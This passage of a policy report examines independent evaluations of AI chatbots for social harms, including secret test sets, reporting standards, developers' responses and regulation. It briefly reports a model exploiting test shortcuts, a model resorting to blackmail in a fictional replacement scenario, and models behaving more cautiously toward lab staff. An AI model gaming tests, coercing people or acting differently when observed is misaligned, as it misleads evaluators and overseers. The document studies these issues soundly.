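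Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that the negotiations involved editorial restrictions until October. It reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six METR evaluators can do so without a company veto.

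METR may have received better terms than a newcomer would because it had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, research on social harms is at a disadvantage, since most organisations that test crisis advice or voting information would be newcomers. Anthropic noted in September that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. Each evaluator therefore has to negotiate its own terms, and a small charity has less bargaining power than METR.

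OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Editorial independence is less useful to evaluators who cannot see the evidence they would want to report.

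### Facts, secrets and conclusions

A developer may object to a draft because it contains an error, reveals something dangerous or confidential, or reaches a conclusion the developer disagrees with. If a report on crisis advice names the wrong version of the chatbot, the evaluator must correct it. If it prints a real user's conversation or a reliable way round a filter, the evaluator should cut the passage. But if the developer disagrees with the report's conclusion that the chatbot is unsafe for teenagers, it should publish a reply.

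A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator might discover that a chatbot fails in long conversations because its safety filter reads only the latest few messages. That explanation could be a trade secret and could also help attackers. The evaluator could publish the failure rate, state that it has withheld the cause, and ask an outside reader with full access to confirm that the omission doesn't weaken the conclusion.

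Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions rather than the material itself. Neither reason applies to most findings about social harms. For example, a report that a chatbot gives the wrong polling date doesn't reveal how the developer trained it.

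METR's work on catastrophic risk shows how an outside organisation can report on confidential material. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which discusses both the report's argument and the redactions in the public version. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on non-public information, and still concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

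Anthropic planned to revise that section of its report, so readers could have found a criticism of text that no longer existed. METR (2026) therefore published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that readers refer to the original. An evaluator of crisis advice could likewise publish both the original failure rate and the rate after the developer's fix.

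Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. The proposal concerns models that covertly pursue their own goals, but it would also work for a claim such as "our chatbot directs users at risk of suicide to human help". Evaluators can publish whether a claim holds without revealing the confidential information behind it. However, if a developer has made no claim about discrimination, evaluators have nothing to test on that subject, so someone other than the developer must be able to add claims.

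### Public and secret test cases

Evaluators also have to decide whether to publish their test cases. Anyone can check a published case for an unrealistic user, a political slant or a mistake in the rubric. But developers can train on it, deliberately or because it turns up in text collected from the web. Keeping cases secret makes this less likely, but readers then have to trust that the cases are fair and realistic.

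Test cases are also hard to keep secret, because the tester has to send them to the model. After the first run, the developer, which has the strongest reason to want the cases, may have all of them in its logs. They are exposed to the developer unless it agrees not to keep them or train on them, or the test runs in a secure enclave.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if evaluators moved from public to secret cases. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each company has some level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus random noise, and customers' satisfaction depends on how well the company does in the areas they need. The researchers measured the gap between score and satisfaction.

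In runs where language models made the companies' decisions and all 13 benchmarks used secret cases, the gap narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When the companies followed fixed rules instead, the gap narrowed on nine.

The gap can widen because the simulated secret cases weight abilities slightly differently from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge, but its secret version gives more weight to reasoning, at which the companies are better. Suppose a model scores 0.6 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. If the public version weights them 65% and 35%, the model gets 0.67. If the secret version weights them 45% and 55%, it gets 0.71, although neither the model nor its customers' satisfaction has changed.

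When Dave and colleagues kept the cases secret but did not change the weights, the pattern disappeared, so the widening came from measuring something different and not from secrecy alone. In the runs with fixed rules, a change in scoring accounted for at least 93% of the effect, and the companies hardly changed what they developed. The simulation therefore offers little evidence on whether secret cases discourage companies from training for the test, which is the usual reason for keeping cases secret.

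The model is also highly stylised. The researchers chose the weights and defined satisfaction themselves, and they state that the simulation "predicts no real market". When they counted only the customers most concerned with safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. The ten-to-three split is therefore no guide to what would happen with harm tests, but designers can still learn from it that a secret test set may not measure what its public description suggests.

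A mixture of public and secret cases, like AILuminate's, avoids some of these problems. An evaluator with 500 crisis scenarios could choose 100 at random to publish, with their rubrics and transcripts, and keep the other 400 secret. Because the split is random, the two sets should measure nearly the same thing, and a model that does much better on the published cases has probably trained on them. But a sample of 100 would reveal only a large difference, since telling a 2% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 370 scenarios in each set.

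Outsiders can check the secret scenarios without making them public. A clinician and a statistician with no stake in the suite could read all 400 under a confidentiality agreement and report whether they match the published description. Before testing, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of each scenario, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. It would release each scenario on retiring it, and readers could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the one used in the test. An evaluator that replaced 30% of its secret scenarios each year would release 120 a year.

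### What a report on a social harm should contain

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test is meant to support and what evidence shows that the result is valid. It also asks them to describe the tasks, the exact system and its safeguards, the number of attempts, and their checks for distortions, such as a model having seen the answers in training. This is good advice for any test, but the playbook deals with what models can do and how well safeguards hold. A footnote leaves aside claims about propensity, which most tests for social harm examine.

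Some of the playbook's advice would need to change for those tests. To measure a capability, OpenAI wants evaluators to use the setup that produces the model's strongest credible performance. But a test of voting advice should resemble ordinary use, as OpenAI implied when it objected to NPR's experiment. The playbook also says that refusals can hide a model's abilities, whereas in a crisis test a refusal is a failure.

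The playbook's list of details to report doesn't include who paid for the evaluation or what access the developer refused. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that covers both. A report that follows it states who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators must also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

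Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on an item and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. On that last item, all seven reports by outside evaluators scored 0, and only three developer reports scored higher, two from Google and one from Cohere. The sample is small and fairly old, but it suggests that outside evaluators had been slow to disclose facts that readers need to judge their independence.

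For a social harm, a report needs at least the following.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Product | The model version, whether the test used the app or the API, the dates, and the safeguards and settings |
| Cases | How many there were, who wrote them, how often each ran, and which are public |
| Rubric | What counted as a failure, with examples of borderline replies |
| Grader | How many real failures it missed and how many acceptable replies it wrongly failed, according to experts |
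| Uncertainty | A range for each failure rate, and how much the result varied between repeat runs |
| Money and ties | Who paid, who chose the evaluator, and any other business with the developer |
| Access | What the evaluator requested, what the developer refused, and what the evaluator could not assess as a result |
| Review | What the developer saw before publication, which changes it requested, and its reply |

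Kalkar and colleagues add that a report should separate the results of planned tests from those found through further exploration. If an evaluator looks at 40 groups of users, a chatbot will probably appear to treat one of them badly just by chance. That finding may be worth publishing as a reason for a new test, but it is weaker evidence than a difference the evaluator set out to measure.

### Evaluators' mistakes and misleading headlines

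Evaluators' own errors can be large. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites the case in its playbook and asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

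This was a test of capability, but a harm test can go wrong in the same way if it gives a chatbot points for including a crisis-line number in a reply that also helps with a farewell letter. METR found its error because people read what the model had done. A tester who looked only at the automated scores would have missed it, whether they worked for the developer or for a charity.

Accurate reports can also lead to misleading headlines. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked for a fictional company and learned from company emails that a new system was about to replace it. Fortune (2025) describes headlines saying that the model had "resorted to blackmail". Anyone who read only the headlines could have thought that the model had blackmailed a real person rather than a fictional one. The article also discusses whether the backlash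 would discourage other companies from being as open.

That was a developer's own test, but independent evaluators have less excuse for a misleading summary, because many of them write press releases to attract attention. They can make misunderstanding less likely by putting the test conditions and the number in the same sentence. For example, an invented summary might read, "In 500 difficult conversations written by clinicians, the free version of the app helped with a farewell letter in 30 (6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 8%)." This is less exciting than "Chatbot writes suicide notes", but a journalist can still write a story about it.

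If the figure turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should show the old figure beside the corrected one, explain the change and tell the outlets that reported the old figure. The template by Staufer and colleagues includes contact details and a way to request corrections, which other researchers could also use to point out errors that made the developer look better.

### How much each reader sees

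Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing results in tiers. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to take corrective action. People resolving a dispute would see the parts relevant to it. If a hospital used a developer's model, the hospital and the developer would each receive the findings about their own system without the other's confidential information. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymised patterns from many evaluations. The public would get a statement with fixed sections on what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations.

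The developer would get a fair hearing but no veto. It could respond to the findings and take technical disputes to a panel of other evaluators, and the assessment record would show any disagreement that remained.

The tiers would protect trade secrets, but the public tier would give too little detail about social harms. A parent could not learn from an overall result whether a chatbot had missed hints of suicide or helped with a farewell letter. The anonymous tier would not help either, because it omits product names. Publishing more detail would also reveal little that is secret, since any customer could have received the same replies. For social harms, the public statement should therefore include the failure rate for each behaviour, the rubric and some transcripts. The restricted tiers could hold the secret cases, real users' conversations and details of the safeguards.

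### One place for the results

Even good reports are hard to compare when they are scattered across company websites, academic papers and news stories. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that gathers about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%.

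Readers could also seldom repeat a test from the published record, because 96.5% of the collection's entries lacked at least one basic setting. The automated collection may have missed some settings that appear in the original documents. The 5% threshold ignores chance variation, so some of the disagreements may be noise. But without a shared record, hardly anyone would notice the disagreements.

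A school choosing a chatbot could use such a record to see the DistressBench and K-Bench results side by side. The site built by Reuel and colleagues has a plain-language view for readers without technical training, which might show, for example, that nobody had documented how the tester prompted the model. The site gives no grades, which is sensible for social harms because a single grade would hide disagreements about what a good reply is.

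Car buyers have had something similar since 1997, when Euro NCAP began publishing standardised crash-test ratings. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because buyers pay attention to the ratings. Conversations about suicide are harder to standardise than crash tests, so a record of AI results would have to include several measures of the same harm.

Whoever runs the record will have some power over evaluators, because leaving a study out could be almost as effective as suppressing it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would also accredit and fund evaluators. Combining these jobs would save money, but one body would then influence who can test, who gets paid and whose results people find. It would be safer for the record to accept results from any tester who supplies the required details, even one the developer did not invite, and to label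 each result with its funding source and the developer's reply. The record should also list the harms for which it has no results, so that a school could see, for example, that it contains no tests of a chatbot's replies to suicidal pupils.

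## Whether developers act on outside findings

Publishing a chatbot's failure rate can warn its users, but only the developer can retrain the model or change the safeguards around it. The developer usually decides for itself whether to do so.

### From a result to a product

Suppose an outside group finds that a chatbot helps with a farewell letter in 6% of conversations with suicidal users. The developer can use that result in several ways, some of them together.

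| Use of the result | What the developer does | What it needs from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Holds back any version that fails more often than an agreed limit | The test cases, or an evaluator who will run them before release |
| Regression test | Runs the same test on every new version, in case the fault returns | The cases and the grader, or close copies |
| Training target | Rewards the model for better replies to such users | The finding and a clear rubric |
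| Product safeguard | Adds a filter, a crisis-line notice or an age limit | The finding and a few examples |
| Public reply | Accepts or disputes the result | The finding, plus the cases if it wants to check them |
| Nothing | Leaves the product as it is | Nothing |

Outside evaluations have the most influence when a developer makes release conditional on their results, but developers have been careful not to promise this. OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform its deployment decisions, so it can still release a model that an assessor has rated poorly.

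Release conditions are also easy to weaken. Suppose a developer agrees to release a chatbot only if it fails in at most 2 of 100 test conversations. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 4% will pass about 23% of the time by luck. If the developer submits five equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.77⁵, or about 73%. The agreement therefore needs a larger test and a limit on resubmissions.

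A regression test requires less of the developer, because the developer can still release a model that fails it. The test still catches new versions that have got worse, like those in the audit by Nepal and colleagues. A developer could write its own test from the published finding, but it might leave out the hardest cases.

Developers can usually change a safeguard knowing only the finding, without the data behind it. After the Wall Street Journal reported on how Meta's chatbots behaved, a Meta spokesperson told Axios (*Mixed messages on AI for teens*, 2025) that the company had made several changes in response. Users could no longer create AI characters under 18 or instruct characters to act as if they were, a rule Meta could write without the newspaper's transcripts.

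### Training against the test

A developer that has the evaluator's cases can also train on them, and the score may then improve much more than the product. Suppose a chatbot fails in 20% of an evaluator's published scenarios and in 20% of similar conversations with real users. After the developer trains it on the scenarios, it fails in only 2% of them. If it has mostly learned how those scenarios are worded, it may still fail in 18% of the conversations with real users.

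A held-out set would expose this, because the model would still fail in about 18% of the secret cases, but it would not expose a model that had learned the rubric. If the rubric gives credit for a crisis-line number, training can teach the model to include the number in every reply, even when it goes on to help with the letter. Its score on the secret cases will rise too, since the grader applies the same rubric to them. Detecting this problem requires a different measure, such as another group's test suite for the same harm or a review of whole replies by clinicians.

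Training the model is still often the best way to fix a fault that an outside evaluation finds, and a developer that avoided it to keep the test valid would be putting the test ahead of its users. The developer can reduce the damage to the test by writing its own training examples from the description of the fault and using the evaluator's cases only to check the result.

A developer's own check of a fix can also be too favourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce that gave models the same tasks but varied whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Staff who test a fix from an account that identifies them may therefore see better behaviour than customers get. This is hard to detect, because older models'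 written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

### How often companies respond in public

In the Belfer Center's November 2026 study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies act on outside findings. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

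Only a minority of these findings were warnings that a particular company could act on. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company documented publicly and attributed explicitly.

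The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings but took binding action in only one case.

The 86% is the share of findings to which companies did not publicly respond, and some of those faults may have been fixed. A company that retrains its model without mentioning an outside report counts as not having responded. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since crediting a report confirms that the fault existed, and a lawyer may advise against that. The published counts don't rule out the possibility that companies silently fixed half of the 154 findings without a public response, in which case the true share of findings with a fix would be (25 + 77) ÷ 179, or 57%, instead of 14%.

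Timing may also have raised the figure, because companies had only about three months to respond to the latest reports before the study appeared. The study also covers published reports, so it would miss faults that invited testers reported privately and developers repaired before release, as well as private warnings that developers ignored.

The method could also make companies look better than they are. A documented mitigation may not work, so companies may not have fixed all 25 of the faults they responded to.

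The main limitation for social harms is that the researchers took their definition of a hazard from the developers' own public safety frameworks, which deal mostly with catastrophic risks. A wrong polling date or a biased assessment of a job applicant would rarely count as a hazard, however many people it affected. The 86% therefore cannot be applied to social harms, for which the figure could be higher or lower. Developers have less reason to act on most social harms because they have made no comparable promises about them. But journalists and parents can understand and repeat a test of a children's chatbot far more easily than a test for help with biological weapons, so developers face more pressure to act on the chatbot results.

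Unannounced fixes are also easier to detect when the harm is social, because an outsider can run the same test again on the public product. Two researchers did this for facial analysis software in 2018.

### Gender Shades and the repeat audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades*, her study with Timnit Gebru, used portraits of members of parliament, chosen to include enough women and darker-skinned people. All three were almost always right about lighter-skinned men and did worst on darker-skinned women. Gizmodo Australia reports error rates for those women of 34.5% for Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, and 34.7% for IBM. Microsoft's was 20.8%, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

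The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 without naming any of them in it. The names became public in February 2018, in a New York Times article and then at a conference. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

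| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Error for all faces, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

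All three companies named in the first audit improved most on darker-skinned women, the group for which their error rates had been highest. In 2018, the two companies left out of that audit had error rates for darker-skinned women close to those of the named companies a year earlier, even though both classified every lighter-skinned man correctly.

The comparison suggests a causal effect, but it isn't an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They added Amazon because it was selling facial recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first study. Stronger evidence for a causal effect is that IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates.

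Face++ is a useful check on the Belfer count, because anyone looking only for a public, attributed response would have missed its improvement. Its maker seemed the least responsive of the three named companies, at least in English-language statements, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 30.4 percentage points, the largest improvement in the study.

IBM ran its software on a copy of the auditors' test and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the repeat audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the photographs for which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted the software's best guess every time. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer who used every answer would have got the higher error rate.

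The auditors did not share their photographs with anyone between the two tests, so it is less likely that the companies made these improvements by simply training on the test. But the published study was detailed enough for a company to build a similar set, so the companies could still have tuned their software to photographs of the same kind.

### Repairs that stop at the edge of the test

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined whether the improvement had spread to other tasks. In October 2019 they tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then auditors had publicly tested Microsoft's and Amazon's software on gender classification, and both companies had released new versions. No published audit had covered Clarifai.

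In gender classification, the gap in accuracy between the groups each system classified best and worst was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points in the 2018 audit. The two tests used different photographs, and the celebrity portraits in the newer one may be easier to classify, but Clarifai's result shows that they were not easy for every system. Amazon therefore seems to have improved after its audit results were published, as the first three companies had.

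Large disparities remained in age estimation after the improvements on gender. The gap was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and darker-skinned women were again the worst served. Raji and colleagues had no earlier figures for age, so they could not tell whether these gaps had also narrowed. They suggest that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks on which they have been publicly tested.

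A fix can also cause a new harm. IBM built a more varied dataset of faces from photos on Flickr, partly to address the weakness that *Gender Shades* had found. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the users who uploaded the photos nor the people in them had agreed to be part of a facial recognition dataset. The companies improved accuracy, which the audit had measured, but Raji and colleagues also question whether software should classify people by gender at all, since even an accurate version excludes non-binary people.

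The larger commercial decisions did not come until June 2020, during mass protests for racial equality in the United States, when IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. Civil rights groups had been citing the audits in their campaigns for two years, so the research probably helped, but it took the protests to make the companies give up business.

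Something similar may be happening with chatbots and mental health. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that the leading products had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, which most of the lawsuits and headlines were about, but still could not safely handle the full range of conditions, including ongoing anxiety and depression. The improvement cannot be credited to outside tests alone. *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*, a news report on xAI's chatbot Grok, says that Character.AI, which faces lawsuits over several teenagers' suicides, removed its chatbot for users under 18. OpenAI introduced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages. Legislators were also investigating these products and passing laws on them.

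### The teddy bear that talked about matches

The clearest recent case of an outside test leading to a change is that of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, tested Kumma and other toys with built-in chatbots. The bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, explained how to find and light matches and, when the researchers raised the subject, talked about sex in detail.

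OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access a day after the report came out, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only the bear, but then suspended sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

There is good evidence that the test caused this. The suspension followed within a day, and AFP quotes FoloToy as saying it acted after "the concerns raised in your report". The U.S. PIRG Education Fund told its supporters that the suspension of sales was a direct result of its work, which seems fair. Senators also expressed concern about AI toys in a letter (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025), but it is dated 16 December, about a month too late to have played a part. OpenAI did have another reason to act quickly, as it was entering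 a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, and the story broke shortly before Christmas.

In its statement, however, OpenAI said only that it suspended the developer "for violating our policies". The Belfer definition requires explicit attribution, so under a strict reading this response, which took one day, might not count.

FoloToy resumed selling the bear after an internal audit of about a week, saying that it had improved its content moderation, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. When AFP checked the company's website, the bear was on sale with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism later saw newer OpenAI models listed as options on the toy's web portal, though neither FoloToy nor OpenAI confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. Parents could not easily tell which model their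 child was talking to. OpenAI enforced its policy by cutting FoloToy off, but this made children safer only if the replacement model behaved better, and neither company published evidence that it did.

### Ten chatbots and a boy planning an attack

In November and December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN set up accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. They tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios in which the user seemed to be planning school shootings, assassinations or synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help and only Claude reliably discouraged the user. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%.

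After CCDH and CNN published the results in March 2026, Meta told CNN it had put a fix in place but did not describe it. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Character.AI mentioned no changes, but pointed to its disclaimers and the fictional nature of its characters.

These replies are much weaker evidence of an effect than the suspension of FoloToy. Meta's fix was probably a response to the test, since Meta described it when asked about the test. Google and OpenAI would almost certainly have released their new models anyway, because both companies release models every few months and the tests were already at least two months old. OpenAI was also under pressure over a real attack. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* recounts that the company had banned the account of the person who later carried out a school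 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not told the police.

It is easy to test whether the changes worked. Suppose Meta's fix had reduced the rate of assistance from 97% to 50%. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, about ten responses before the change and ten after it would be enough to detect the drop. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but even 50 responses would take a volunteer only an afternoon. The companies could have published such a comparison with their replies. Without one, parents learn no more from Meta's "fix" than from Microsoft's statement, after the voting test, that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

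### Which findings get a response

Naming the product seems to help, but it is not enough. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved on the audited task, and Amazon did so after the next audit named it. However, all 211 adverse findings in the Belfer study concerned an identifiable model or developer, and most of those with significant risk drew no attributed response.

Comparing a product with its rivals puts more pressure on its developer than evaluating it alone. A company that learns its product is wrong about a third of darker-skinned women will find it harder to say that the problem is hard if a competitor's error rate is 1.5%. CCDH made the same argument about chatbots, reasoning that Claude's refusals prove that effective safeguards exist. Sales staff at the better company can also quote the comparison, which gives the worse one a commercial reason to catch up.

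A third advantage is that the developer can reproduce the finding. When Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini a high risk for children, Google accepted that some responses "weren't working as intended" and added safeguards, according to Samaa TV. But it objected that some of the criticism might concern features that minors cannot use, and that it had not received the exact questions. An evaluator can answer these objections by sharing a few full transcripts that show the date and the type of account. The dates also help when a company says that a test is out of date. Meta told Education Week (2025) that Common Sense Media had tested its chatbot for mental health support before important updates for teenagers, and readers need to know when the tests and updates took place to judge that claim.

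The toy case suggests that developers are also more likely to act when the behaviour clearly breaks a written rule. OpenAI already had policies to protect minors and could cut off a customer that violated them, so it did not have to decide whether a toy bear should explain how to light matches. Few developers have equally clear rules on how long a chatbot should keep recommending help to someone who has declined it.

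These patterns come from a handful of cases, most of which became well known because a company acted. A better test would compare the 25 findings in the Belfer study that drew a response with the 154 that did not, to see whether the evaluators behind the 25 had more often ranked rival developers, supplied transcripts or tested again.

Of these features, a repeat test most deserves to be standard practice, whether or not it makes companies more likely to act. It is the only one that can show whether the product improved, and it detects both unannounced fixes and promised fixes that were never made. It also takes little extra work, because the evaluator already has the cases and the rubric. An evaluator could announce the date of the second test when it publishes the first. The developer would then have a deadline and know that the evaluator would publish the new failure rate next to the old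 one.

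## How regulators can use independent evaluations

An outside evaluation is harder for a developer to ignore when a regulator relies on it. Regulators can use evaluations to set a standard, require a test, support an investigation or lawsuit, choose what the government buys, or give legal protection to systems that pass. Uses in which a mistake does more damage need better evidence.

### What each use requires

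A regulator that sets a standard for crisis advice usually has to justify it. American courts can strike down an agency's rule if the agency hasn't given adequate reasons. The regulator therefore needs several studies showing that the problem is widespread, and preferably a comparison of products showing that some companies already do better. Writing a minimum score on one evaluation suite into law would be risky, because DistressBench and K-Bench rank Claude Fable 5 very differently, so a law based on one would reward different behaviour from a law based on the other. Until experts agree more closely, a regulator could require companies to publish failure rates for a list of behaviours without setting a pass mark.

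NTIA points out that official audits also need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. One commenter told the agency that if auditors can be held liable for false assurance, their audits should rely on questions that are as close as possible to yes-or-no. Such questions would make audits more consistent, but the easiest ones to answer can be the least informative. For example, an auditor can easily check whether a reply contains a crisis-line number, but not whether the reply would help the person reading it.

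When the law requires a system to pass a test, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a chatbot may fail in at most 2% of conversations about suicide, and a test finds 3 failures in 300. The observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. Because that interval includes 2%, the developer can't prove that the chatbot is within the limit, and the regulator can't prove that it is over. Whoever has the burden of proof loses, and so has a reason to pay for a larger test. With 10 failures in 1,000 conversations, the interval would narrow to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the developer would have proved its case.

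Testing a chatbot before release can keep a faulty one from reaching anyone, but a single test at that stage is not enough, because social harms depend heavily on the product around the model and models change every few months. Tests after release can examine the app people actually use and, with the right access, a sample of their conversations.

A regulator can open an investigation with much weaker evidence than it needs to win a case. If a charity tests a company's model on 60 scenarios and gets several dangerous replies, the regulator has good reason to demand the company's records, even though 60 scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. To win a civil case, the regulator must usually show that a breach of the law is more likely than not.

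Someone who sues over an injury generally also has to show that the chatbot contributed to it. If a study finds that a chatbot helps with a farewell letter in 6% of conversations, that does not show that it helped a particular user, so the user's own transcript is better evidence. But the study may show that the company knew about the fault, especially if the evaluator sent the company the results before the injury. American federal judges consider whether others can test an expert's method and whether it has a known error rate, so an evaluator who has published the test cases and the grader's errors can more easily defend the study in court.

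US federal employment law divides the burden of proof in some discrimination cases. The applicant first shows that a selection method screens out one group disproportionately. The employer must then show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. An independent evaluation could supply the applicant's evidence.

A government agency buying a chatbot can put the whole burden of proof on the seller, because it can decline to buy. It mainly needs a fair comparison of the competing products, set up as its staff and the public would use them. A model that does well in a consumer app may still be unsuitable for a benefits office. The agency could have an evaluator run the same secret test cases on every bidder's product and require a yearly retest in the contract.

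Regulators need the strongest evidence when they give legal protection to systems that pass an evaluation, because a wrong result can deprive an injured person of compensation. Suppose 70 of 100 chatbots have a true failure rate of 1%, the other 30 have a rate of 4%, and a chatbot passes if it fails in no more than 2 of 100 test conversations. About 64 of the better chatbots and 7 of the worse ones will pass, so roughly one in ten protected chatbots will be one of the worse ones. That error rate might be acceptable in a buyer's guide, but it is hard to justify when people harmed by those seven chatbots would find it harder to sue.

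### The law in late 2026

Most of the schemes that refer to independent auditors or evaluators have yet to take full effect.

| Scheme | Who is tested | For which harms | Compulsory? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic risks | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic risks | The safety rules are, but they include no outside audit | The developer's safety framework |
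| California SB 813 | Systems whose companies choose to hire an IVO | Not limited to one kind | No | The state's criteria for IVOs, with no duty to publish test results |
| California AB 1405 | Companies that hire an auditor to check compliance with state law | Whatever the relevant law covers | Auditors must register from 2029 | Information about the auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Systems whose companies volunteer | Harms covered by state-set standards | No | No general duty to publish each result |
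| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks | Only for companies that sign the code, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to address the risks |
| New York City's hiring law | Automated hiring tools | Race and sex discrimination | Yes, a yearly audit | A summary of the results |

Illinois has the most demanding of the three state laws on powerful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside audits of developers that make such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote. The auditor does not have to test a model. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company had followed its procedures even if those procedures were poor at finding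 dangerous behaviour.

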